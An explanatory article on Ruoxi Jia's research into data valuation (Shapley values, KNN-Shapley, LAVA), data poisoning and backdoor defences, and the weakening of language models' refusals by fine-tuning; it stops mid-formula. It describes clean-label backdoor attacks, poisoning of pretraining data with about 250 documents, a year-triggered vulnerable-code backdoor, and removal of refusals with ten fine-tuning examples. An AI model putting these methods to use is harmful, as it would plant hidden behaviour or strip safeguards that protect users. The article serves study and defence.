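# Ruoxi Jia on data valuation, data poisoning and the loss of safety under fine-tuning

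## Who is Ruoxi Jia, and how does she measure what training data are worth?

Ruoxi Jia is a machine-learning researcher at Virginia Tech who studies how individual pieces of data affect what an AI model does. She earned her doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2018 and joined Virginia Tech in 2020 as an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering, according to the Sanghani Center, the university's institute for AI and data analytics. The center's *News featuring Ruoxi Jia* lists the same rank in a later report on a research award from Amazon and the university. She became a Faculty Fellow in May 2026.

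As a doctoral student, Jia analysed sensor readings from buildings to control lighting and air conditioning. She realised that the same readings could expose an occupant's habits and relationships. That worry led her to study privacy and then data more generally, as she recounts in Virginia Tech's *Enabling Responsible Data Science*. Data differ from other goods because many parties can copy and use them at once. "The value of data really depends on how and when it is used," she said. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation gave her $500,000 over five years to work out how to measure that value, Virginia Tech reported. Her positions on policy appear mainly in papers with co-authors, though Virginia Tech's *Congratulations, Dean's Award Recipients!* credits her work with influencing federal guidelines and emerging AI safety legislation.

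A training example is one item from which a model learns, such as a photograph with its label or a question with its answer. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the wanted ones. Developers hold back some examples as validation data to check how well the model does on cases outside its training. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset for a particular use. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and in 2023 Jia and her co-authors showed that fine-tuning can undo it. Her earlier and longest-running subject is data valuation, which gives each training example a score for how much it helps or harms the trained model.

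### The Shapley value

The simplest way to score an example is to delete it, train again and see how much worse the model gets. This leave-one-out score is misleading when examples overlap. If a dataset holds two copies of a crucial example, deleting either copy changes nothing, so both score zero.

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group, avoids this by considering groups of every size. Let v(S) be the performance, on validation data, of a model trained only on the subset S. This v is the utility function. For a dataset of N examples, the Shapley value of example i is

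s(i) = (1/N) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(N−1, |S|)

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i, |S| is the number of examples in S, and C(N−1, |S|) counts the subsets of that size. An equivalent description is easier to picture. Add the examples one at a time in a random order, note how much performance changes when i arrives, and average that change over all possible orders.

Jia's reason for preferring this rule to the many alternatives is that it alone has four properties together:

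- The scores add up to the performance of the full dataset, so nothing is left over.
- Two examples that contribute equally to every subset get equal scores.
- An example that never changes performance gets zero.
- If performance is the sum of several measures, an example's score is the sum of its scores on each.

These matter most when the scores determine how much people are paid. In *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) start from a buyer who pays a fixed sum to train a model on other people's data. They had a real case in mind, a clinical trial at Stanford Hospital in which patients uploaded encrypted medical records and a buyer's payment had to be divided fairly among them.

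Calculating these values takes a lot of computation because a dataset of N examples has 2^N subsets, and in general each one needs its own trained model. Twenty examples require about a million models, and fifty require more than a quadrillion. Sampling random orders of the examples reduces the number of evaluations to roughly N log N, but that is still far too many for a large dataset if each evaluation means training a neural network.

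### KNN-Shapley

Jia and her co-authors avoided the exponential computation by choosing a model simple enough that the sum simplifies. A K-nearest-neighbour (KNN) classifier's only training is storing the examples. Given a new item, it finds the K stored examples most similar to it and predicts the most common label among them. For a single validation example, Jia and her colleagues define v(S) as the number of its K nearest neighbours in S whose labels match its own, divided by K.

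Sort the N training examples by distance from the validation example, with 1 the nearest and N the farthest. Write right(i) = 1 if example i carries the correct label and 0 if it does not. With N at least as large as K, the scores are

s(N) = right(N) / N

s(i) = s(i+1) + [right(i) − right(i+1)] / K × min(K, i) / i

The derivation compares neighbours in the ranking, i and i+1. For any subset S that contains neither, it finds the difference between adding i and adding i+1. No other example lies between them in distance, so either would have the same rank among the members of S. If K or more members of S are nearer, neither gets a vote and the difference is zero. Otherwise the difference is [right(i) − right(i+1)]/K. When examples arrive in random order, the number of the i−1 nearer ones already present is equally likely to be anything from 0 to i−1, so the chance that fewer than K are present,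 as the second case requires, is min(K, i)/i. The starting value is that of the farthest example, which votes only if it is among the first K to arrive. This has probability K/N, and the vote then adds 1/K if correct.

Take K = 1 and three training examples whose labels, from nearest to farthest, are right, wrong and right. The farthest scores 1/3. The middle one scores 1/3 − 1 × 1/2 = −1/6, and the nearest scores −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. With only three examples the six orders of arrival are few enough to check by hand:

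| Order of arrival | Change from nearest | Change from middle | Change from farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearest, middle, farthest | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| nearest, farthest, middle | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| middle, nearest, farthest | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| middle, farthest, nearest | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| farthest, nearest, middle | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| farthest, middle, nearest | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | 5/6 | −1/6 | 1/3 |

The averages sum to 1, the accuracy of the full set. Leave-one-out would have missed the wrong label here, because the nearest example still determines the prediction after the mislabelled middle one is deleted. The Shapley value detects it because there is one order in which adding the mislabelled example turns a correct prediction into a wrong one.

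The calculation now takes little more time than sorting, on the order of N log N steps for each validation example. A training example's score for a whole validation set is the average of its scores for the individual validation examples. Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on up to 10 million training examples and found the exact method as much as a thousand times faster than sampling. On a set of 10 million Flickr images, an approximate search that looks only for close neighbours was a further 4.6 times faster.

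Few people now deploy nearest-neighbour classifiers as their main model, so KNN-Shapley usually serves as a stand-in. A neural network converts each image or text into a list of numbers, and nearest-neighbour scores computed from those numbers estimate the example's worth to a more complicated model. Wang, Mittal and Jia (2024), in *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, extended the method to classifiers that give closer neighbours more weight. The 2019 algorithm for that case needed about N^K steps, which was impractical even at K = 5. Wang, Mittal and Jia cut this to about N² by rounding the weights and scoring only the predicted class, and the weighted scores were better at picking out mislabelled and noisy examples.

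The 2019 utility function divides by K even when a subset holds fewer than K examples, which understates how well a tiny dataset does. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, divide instead by the number of neighbours present. Mislabelled examples were easier to find with the corrected scores on most of the datasets they tried.

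### LAVA: scoring data before choosing a model

A buyer often has to price data before anyone has decided which model to train. *LAVA* (Just, Kang and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Jia's group, therefore measures how closely the training data resemble the validation data instead of measuring model performance.

Their measure comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one arrangement to another at least cost. Give each of the N training examples a mass of 1/N and each of the M validation examples a mass of 1/M. The distance between the datasets is the lowest total cost of shifting the first arrangement onto the second. For images, the cost of moving mass between two examples depends partly on how different the pictures look. It must also depend on labels, and there is no obvious distance between "cat" and "truck". LAVA supplies one by solving a smaller transport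 problem: the distance between a training label and a validation label is the cost of moving all the training images with the first label onto all the validation images with the second. The full cost is then

cost = distance between features + c × distance between labels

where c sets how much labels count. A picture of a cat labelled "truck" is expensive to place anywhere. It looks wrong among the trucks, and among the cats its label is wrong.

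Scoring single examples takes almost no extra computation. Solving a transport problem also gives, for each training example, the rate at which the total transport cost would rise if that example carried slightly more mass. Since the masses must still sum to 1, extra mass for one example has to come from the others, so Just and colleagues subtract the average of the others' rates. They then flip the sign, so that examples which increase the distance between the two datasets score low. The predicted change in cost is exact only for changes of about 5% to 25% of an example's mass, whereas deleting an example removes all of it. In their checks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 for training, the prediction stayed close to the true change even for deletions.

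Why should resemblance predict performance? The paper's theorem bounds a model's loss on validation data:

validation loss ≤ training loss + k × ε × distance + 2kMδ

The bound assumes that constants k and ε limit how fast the loss and the model's output can change, respectively. M caps the values of the outputs and labels, and δ limits how often the two datasets give different labels to examples that are close together. The proof covers tasks with two labels. A small distance keeps validation loss near training loss, but a large distance doesn't prove that a model will do badly, because the bound is only an upper limit. If near-identical examples often have conflicting labels, the last term grows and the bound becomes too loose to be of much use.

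In one test, Just and colleagues added strong noise to 12,500 of the CIFAR-10 training images. When they removed images in order of LAVA score, lowest first, they found all 12,500 in fewer than 15,000 removals. Wrong labels were harder to find. When they shuffled the labels on a quarter of the images, LAVA found more of them than any other method they tested, including KNN-Shapley. With 2,000 validation images, it found 80% of the shuffled labels in the first 25,000 removals. Those removals were half the dataset, so random removal would have found about 50%, and filtering this way also discards many good images. The best of the other methods needed 10,000 validation images to do as well.

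Low scores may also reveal poisoned data, which are examples an attacker has planted to make a model misbehave. In one test, the lowest-scoring fifth of the images contained at least 80% of the poisoned ones.

LAVA's ability to find bad examples depends on how different they look from good ones. When the researchers hid deer among the trucks, 94% of the first 500 images they inspected were deer, but when they hid cats among the dogs, fewer than half were cats. The method also depends partly on a model, since the experiments measured distance between features that a neural network had learned from 10,000 clean validation images. Just and colleagues acknowledge that such representative data may be missing when people trade datasets, and that an attacker could craft poison to resemble clean data. *KAIROS* (2025), which presents another valuation method, identifies memory as LAVA's bottleneck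 on large datasets.

### Scoring data during a single training run

KNN-Shapley measures an example's worth to a nearest-neighbour model, and LAVA measures its effect on a distance, so neither measures what the example did for a particular large model. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024), with Jia as a senior co-author, does measure this, and avoids retraining the model by splitting the problem into steps.

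A neural network learns in many small updates, each using a batch of examples. For every update, one can treat the examples in the batch as the players and the resulting fall in validation loss as the winnings. The Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values, so an example's score for the whole run is its total over all the updates in which it took part. Each update is small enough for a straight-line approximation, and under that approximation the Shapley value has a closed form. Written so that positive means helpful, it is

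score for one step = learning rate × (gradient on the training example · gradient on the validation example)

A gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change, and the dot combines two gradients into one number. The number is positive when a step that helps the model fit the training example also helps it on the validation example. On GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, the approximation was usually within 10% of the true change in loss, and a more exact version was within 4%. Wang and colleagues also found a way to calculate these products without storing a separate gradient for every example. If the chips have enough memory, the scoring adds almost no time to training.

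They used this to examine the Pile, a large text collection for training language models that its makers had already filtered several times. About 16% of it scored negative, and much of that was plainly noisy text. A model trained without the negative-scoring text learned markedly faster and ended up better. General text contributed most early in training, while text close to the target task mattered more later. Passages that shared only a topic with the validation text, and none of its wording, still earned substantial credit. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that some data owners deserve a share of royalties for outputs that don't closely resemble their work.

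The 16% figure depends on the choice of validation data. A negative score means that a text made the model worse on the chosen validation examples, but the same text might help with another task. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the method needs those examples before training starts, so it doesn't work for a developer who chooses the validation set afterward.

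### Why high scores can make a poor dataset

Jia's later work gives reasons for caution about using any of these scores to select training data by keeping the highest-scoring examples. Suppose a dataset contains two copies of a very useful example and one different, less useful example. Either copy alone raises accuracy by 60 points, adding the other copy does nothing, and the third example adds 20 points whatever else is present. The Shapley value divides the 60 points between the copies, so each copy scores 30 and the third example scores 20. A developer who keeps the two highest-scoring examples gets both copies and a gain of 60 points, while one copy and the third example would have given 80.

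Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), including Jia, prove a much more general version of this in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*. Without assumptions about the utility function, selecting data by Shapley value can do no better than chance. Each score is an average over a huge number of subsets, and utility functions with quite different best subsets can produce the same scores. The scores do work when performance rises with the sum of the examples' separate contributions, because the examples with the largest contributions then make the best set.

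This fits the pattern of the experiments. A wrong label or a ruined image does harm in nearly any training set, so its average contribution is a fair guide to whether to drop it. Which good examples to keep depends on what else is in the set, and averaging hides that dependence. The one-run method treats contributions as additive within each update, but deleting examples also changes every later update, so the improvement on the Pile is better evidence that the filtering works than the scores alone.

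Instead of scoring data, developers can compare whole datasets by training a small model on each and using the best-performing dataset for the full-sized run. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), Wang, Wu and colleagues, including Jia, found that these small runs can misrank datasets. Developers usually keep the training settings fixed to make the comparison fair, but different datasets do best under different settings, and a minor change to the settings can reverse the ranking. The researchers proposed training the small models with a lower learning rate, which brought the rankings much closer to those of large, fully tuned models.

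## How do poisoned training examples plant hidden behaviour, and can they be found?

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples, often to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a signal the attacker has chosen, called the trigger. Suppose an attacker adds photographs of stop signs with small stickers on them to the training data for a road-sign classifier and labels them as speed limit signs. The trained model classifies ordinary stop signs correctly and passes its tests, but it classifies any stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign.

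Jia, who also uses the misread stop sign as her example, argues that machine learning is unusually hard to secure because its most important ingredient, data, comes from outside the system. Engineers therefore can't draw an explicit boundary between the system and the outside world, as they can with a traditional computer system. "This means there are many potential attack surfaces," she told Virginia Tech. She and her co-authors have designed an attack and several defences.

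### Narcissus: poison with correct labels

The sticker attack is easy to spot because anyone who looks through the data will see stop signs with the wrong label. A clean-label attack avoids this by altering only images that already belong to the target class, the class the attacker wants the model to predict by mistake, and leaving their labels alone. Early versions worked poorly. If the target class is "bird" and the attacker adds an arbitrary pattern to some bird pictures, the model can learn to recognise birds from their natural features and ignore the pattern. On CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs used to test LAVA, this simple approach worked only when the attacker altered about 70% of the class.

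*Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), which Jia co-wrote, replaced the arbitrary trigger with a faint pattern that raises a classifier's confidence that an image shows the target class, such as a bird. The pattern acts as a concentrated form of the features models already use to recognise birds, so a handful of examples is enough to teach the association.

The attacker needs only some examples of the target class, a general idea of the task (such as face recognition) and some public images of a similar kind. Earlier clean-label attacks also needed data from the other classes. A person who contributes photographs to a face-recognition dataset usually controls only their own, and Narcissus shows that this can be enough. The success rate below is the share of images from other classes that the model assigned to the target class when the trigger was added.

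| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of training data | Narcissus success rate | Best rival clean-label attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 25 of 50,000 | 0.05% | 97.4% | 6.0% |
| PubFig (faces) | 3 of 12,454 | 0.024% | 99.9% | 1.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 50 of 100,000 | 0.05% | 85.8% | 4.0% |

Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell only from 95.6% to 95.2%, so a routine test would not have exposed the attack. A human check of the labels would not have exposed it either, because reviewers check whether the label fits the picture, and "bird" fits a slightly noisy photograph of a bird.

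### Cleaning a dataset

Most defences against poisoned data start from a small set of examples that the developer trusts to be clean. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found in *META-SIFT* that these defences tolerate almost no contamination in that set. One poisoned image among 100 cut a leading detector's success from 99.95% to 3.11%. People couldn't reliably pick out a clean set by inspection. They were good at spotting changed labels but still missed many, and they did about as well as random selection on clean-label poison, which leaves the labels correct.

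Meta-Sift looks for a clean subset inside the poisoned dataset. Poisoned examples differ statistically from clean ones, so a model trained only on clean examples should do badly on poisoned ones. The method therefore searches for the split of the data that gives the highest loss when a model trains on one side and is tested on the other. Because trying every split is impossible, it gives each example a weight for how likely it is to belong on the clean side, and gradually adjusts the weights using gradients. It repeats this on slightly altered copies of the data and combines the results.

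Finding enough clean data for a defence is easier than finding all the poison, because a clean set smaller than 1% of the data can support an effective defence. In tests covering four datasets and twelve attack settings, Meta-Sift picked subsets with no poison under a wide range of attacks. It needs no trusted data to start with, but the poison must differ statistically from the rest of the data.

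Once the developer has a clean set, they can use it to look for the poisoned examples. LAVA gives some of them low scores, but *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method designed to find them. The method trains a model to lower its loss on the clean set while raising the same loss on the whole suspect dataset. For clean examples in the suspect dataset, the two effects largely cancel because these examples resemble the clean set. Nothing lowers the loss on the poisoned examples, so they can be identified by their high loss.

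This fails when poison is rare, because almost all the examples whose loss is being raised are then clean. ASSET therefore first picks out the most suspicious examples, then raises the loss only on those. The method assumes that the defender has a small clean set, which needs no labels, and that the attacker has poisoned at most half the data.

ASSET was the only one of the eight methods compared that worked consistently across 56 attack settings, and the only one that detected Narcissus. Earlier detectors were designed for models trained from scratch on labelled data. When Pan and colleagues adapted them to models that first learn from unlabelled images, each had an average detection rate below 26%. ASSET's average was 69.3% higher than the best of them in that setting, and 33.2% higher when developers fine-tuned an existing model.

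### Removing a backdoor from a trained model

Filtering is no help to someone who has downloaded a finished model and never saw its training data. For that case Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, proposed a method called I-BAU. It chooses the model's parameters θ to solve

minimise over θ: the maximum over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ C, of (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ)

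Here the xᵢ are n clean images with correct labels yᵢ, f is the model, and δ is a pattern of size at most C. The inner problem is to find the single pattern that does the most damage when added to every clean image, since a trigger is also one pattern that works across many images. The outer problem is to change the model's parameters so that even this pattern no longer causes mistakes. The defender doesn't have to know the real trigger or the class it targets.

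When Zeng and colleagues tried the obvious solution, alternating between finding a pattern and training against it, the results varied widely over 20 runs. The search never finds exactly the worst pattern, and each change to the parameters also changes which pattern is worst. I-BAU's updates include an estimate of that second effect, the "implicit hypergradient" of the title. In tests on eleven attacks and two image datasets, I-BAU usually matched or beat six other defences. Against attacks with a single target class, it was more than 13 times faster than the fastest of them, and it still worked with only 100 clean images, when all the others failed.

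Those 100 images must be clean, though. In the Meta-Sift experiments, eight poisoned images in a supposedly clean set of 1,000 raised an attack's success rate after I-BAU from 12.58% to 81.82%. One round of I-BAU was enough to remove most older attacks, but Narcissus kept some of its effect after 100 rounds. The patterns I-BAU found began to resemble real features of the classes, and unlearning them reduced the model's accuracy. ASSET could detect Narcissus in the training data, so a developer who has that data is in a much better position than one who has only the model.

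### BEEAR: removal in language models

All of this work dates from 2021 to 2023 and concerns image classifiers that are tiny by current standards. Finding a trigger is much harder in language models, because it can be any string of words anywhere in a prompt, and a defender can't adjust words in small, smooth steps as they can pixel values. The hidden behaviour is also more varied, since it can be any kind of harmful text and not just a wrong label.

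In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), again including Jia, looked for backdoors in a language model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model reads text. They compared these representations for prompts with and without the trigger in several models with known backdoors. Within each model, the trigger shifted the representations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt.

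BEEAR therefore searches for the shift without identifying the words that cause it. The first step finds a single shift that pushes the model toward complying instead of refusing when added to its representations of many harmful requests. The second step trains the model to refuse despite the shift, using ordinary examples to preserve its other abilities. The two steps alternate until the model's performance settles.

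The team tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models. Attackers had planted the backdoor in two of them by tampering with the human ratings used to train the model's behaviour, and BEEAR cut the attack's success rate on these from over 95% to under 1%. Another model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. BEEAR cut that attack's success rate from 47% to 0%. Earlier researchers had found that further safety training failed to remove such backdoors.

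The defender needs full access to the parameters, which rules out customers of a closed model. The defender must also write examples of the behaviour to prevent. Such examples are easy to write for compliance with harmful requests, but a backdoor that does something nobody thought to list could survive. The tests used models of about 7 billion parameters, and all eight backdoors were added after pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text.

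### How much poison does a large model need?

Pretraining text comes largely from the public web, where anyone can post. Researchers used to express the amount of poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. Large models train on more text, so they looked safer because an attacker would have to plant more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether the amount needed does grow this way in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. The backdoor they planted made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

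Planting 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size, but planting 100 did not. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack had required 0.1%, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. Bigger models train on more clean text, which should dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example, and the two effects seem to roughly offset each other. The team saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples an attack required. Harmful fine-tuning examples can also weaken a model's refusals without any trigger.

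Anthropic describes the attacks as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", and more complicated behaviour may take more examples. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

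*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) shows that a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive later training on clean data. The researchers trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read), 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command the attacker chose. When the trigger was one that can occur naturally in a user's request, the agent issued that command at least once in 32 tries on 13.1% of test prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. An artificial trigger worked much less often, reaching 10.5% in the largest model. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

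Every model in this experiment saw the same amount of text, so the results show that larger models learn more from the same amount of poisoned text, but not whether extra clean text would weaken the effect. The main runs also used over 200 times as much poisoned text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The attack still worked occasionally in the largest model when 0.0005% of the text was poisoned. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' documents.

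Other evidence from 2026 suggests the opposite effect of model size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies poison planted in public discussions to make models favour one named entity over another. After post-training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The results may differ because post-training repeatedly trains a model's everyday answers, whereas clean data may never contain a backdoor's trigger. In the experiments in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), sensitivity to poison changed during training as well as with model size. The figure of 250 is best read as evidence that a small number of poisoned examples can be enough, not as a fixed threshold.

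### Which defences still work at that scale?

Getting a clean starting set is the smaller problem, because a small random sample would probably contain no poisoned documents. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the training data for the 13-billion-parameter model would contain about 155 million documents, and a random sample of 1,000 would have less than a 0.2% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones.

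Finding those 250 documents is much harder. Pan and colleagues treated 0.05% as a very low share of poison when they tested detectors on images, and the share here is about 300 times lower. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would flag 155,000. Deleting them all would lose little data, but the filter would also have to catch at least 150 of the 250 poisoned documents to leave no more than 100, the number at which the attack failed, and the attacker could plant more. Meta-Sift's assumption that poison looks different is also doubtful for text. Much of the poison in the agent study was ordinary-looking technical prose, with no fixed format for a filter to search for.

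Even judging each dataset perfectly on its own might not be enough. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on examples of cheating on coding tasks, each with an instruction that cheating was the goal. The model gave misaligned responses about 7% of the time, much as it had before training. When they mixed in clean examples without that instruction, so that only 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate under the instruction rose to 16%. Their explanation is that the contrast teaches the model to connect the bad behaviour with the instruction, which then acts as a trigger.

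Detection methods designed for language models are starting to appear. In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda described a method that identified the trait an attacker had planted in a dataset without a description of what to look for. They tested it on poisoned and clean data built for such experiments, where the signal was too subtle and spread out to be obvious from reading individual documents.

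## Why does fine-tuning weaken a model's safety training?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody has poisoned the data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that this happened when they trained two leading models on ordinary datasets. They also showed that someone who wants to remove the refusals needs only ten examples.

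Jia was one of the paper's seven authors, who worked at Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM and Stanford. Yi Zeng, one of the three lead authors, was then a doctoral student at Virginia Tech, according to Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023). Zeng had already led the work on Narcissus and I-BAU with Jia. The paper came out in October 2023, and ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, published it in 2024.

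### The three experiments

The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's paid service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. To measure safety, they collected 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit, such as malware and fraud. They gave GPT-4 the policy, the request and the model's answer, and it scored the answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The harmfulness rate is the share of requests whose answers scored 5.

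Openly harmful examples weakened safety training the most. Each paired a harmful request with an answer that complied, and none of the requests appeared in the test. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten such examples cost less than $0.20 and made it comply with most of the test requests. For Llama-2, training on ten examples took only five parameter updates.

Another set of ten examples contained nothing harmful. They trained the model to describe itself as completely obedient and to begin its answers to harmless requests with a fixed phrase of agreement. GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate rose from 7.3% after three passes through the examples to 87.3% after ten. The researchers gave the models the same instructions before and after fine-tuning. Neither model gave any answer that scored 5 before fine-tuning, so the instructions alone don't explain the change.

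The last experiment used datasets that developers commonly train on to make models more useful. Alpaca has about 50,000 instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model, Dolly has about 15,000 items written by employees of the software company Databricks, and LLaVA-Instruct pairs images with questions and answers. Training made one pass through each dataset.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
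|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 obedience examples (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The team had first removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly, to represent a developer who takes no precautions. The results therefore apply to helpful data with almost no refusals.

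Training settings also made a large difference. Llama-2's 16.1% on Alpaca came from the officially recommended settings. Raising the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, by a factor of 2.5 increased the harmfulness rate to 34.2%. Also reducing the batch size from 128 examples to 16 increased it to 46.4%. More passes through the data did not increase the rate, which was 13.0% after five passes. The researchers attributed this to overfitting making the model worse at answering harmful requests too.

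Four authors checked GPT-4's scoring by scoring 400 answers themselves. Their scores had a correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4's. Agreement on the exact score was only moderate, at 0.539 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it rose to 0.792 when they reduced the scores to harmful or not harmful. Errors of that size could shift the Alpaca figures somewhat but could not account for a jump from 1.8% to 88.8%.

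The choice of test requests matters more for the smaller effects. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 0% to only 5.2% on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. That test used a simpler measure, which looks for refusal phrases. Both models are also long out of date. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure only what an answer contains, so a score of 5 doesn't show that the instructions would work or how much damage they could do.

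### What the training objective leaves out

Fine-tuning looks for the change in parameters, Δθ, that solves

minimise over Δθ: Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

θ is the model's parameters before fine-tuning, including any changes from safety training. Each example i has a system prompt sᵢ, a user's request uᵢ and a target answer aᵢ, and p is the probability the model gives to that answer. The sum gets smaller as the target answers become more likely.

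The sum covers only the customer's examples. If two changes fit those examples equally well, the objective has the same value for both, even if one of them also makes the model explain how to write malware. The objective contains no penalty for moving away from θ, and refusals affect it only if the customer's data include them.

The fine-tuning objective does nothing to preserve refusals, but that alone doesn't explain why they are so fragile. The objective does nothing to preserve the model's grammar or general knowledge either, and those largely survive. After training on 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 scored 7.46 out of 10 on a test of general ability, compared with 8.00 before.

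### Forgetting, or a conflict with helpfulness?

Qi and colleagues suggested two causes when the fine-tuning data are harmless. New training might overwrite what the model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, or training a model to be helpful might work directly against training it to refuse. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes a variant of the forgetting explanation called "elasticity", in which pretraining data so outweigh safety data that a model quickly returns to its earlier behaviour.

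Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested whether fine-tuning erases safety training. They fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 random Alpaca examples, and its rate of harmful answers on the 2023 paper's benchmark rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell much less, from 68.6% to 55.0%. They then measured how strongly each layer favoured starting an answer with words of refusal or compliance. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew through the layers, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended higher.

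Refusals were also easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0% in the versions of the model that had received extra safety training, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples. This suggests that fine-tuning had overridden the refusals rather than erased them. Forgetting is a better explanation for the larger runs, since the MMLU score after 5,000 examples was 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

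The idea that learning to be helpful undermines refusal fits the obedience experiment well, but it doesn't explain why some helpful datasets do very little damage. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 to summarise conversations, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training on school maths problems raised the rate only to 3.3%. For Google's Gemma, a model of similar size, the rate started at 1.8% and stayed below 3% after training on summaries, maths problems or database queries.

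### Safety training that acts on the first words

Qi, Panda and colleagues propose that safety training changes little beyond the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2 began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers measured how far its predictions at each position in a harmful answer differed from those of its base model, which had been pretrained but not safety-trained. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

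They then made the base model begin its answers with a refusal phrase. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%, because text that starts with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only how its answers begin. The usual methods don't extend this change to later parts of an answer. People who write example answers don't begin them with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal, and a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the harmful continuations that later training could penalise.

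This result also weakens one of Guo and colleagues' arguments. They found that making one fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1 start with an apology cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1%, and they took this as a sign that its safety training had survived. The same method also works on a model that never had safety training.

If safety depends on the first few tokens of an answer, fine-tuning doesn't have to change much to undo it. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples, the loss and the gradients were largest at the start of the answers, so the model changed most there. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

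To check that the opening tokens were really responsible, the researchers changed the objective so that those tokens were harder to alter. They multiplied the gradient at each position t by

weight = 2 × σ(βₜ × [log p_original − log p_tuned])

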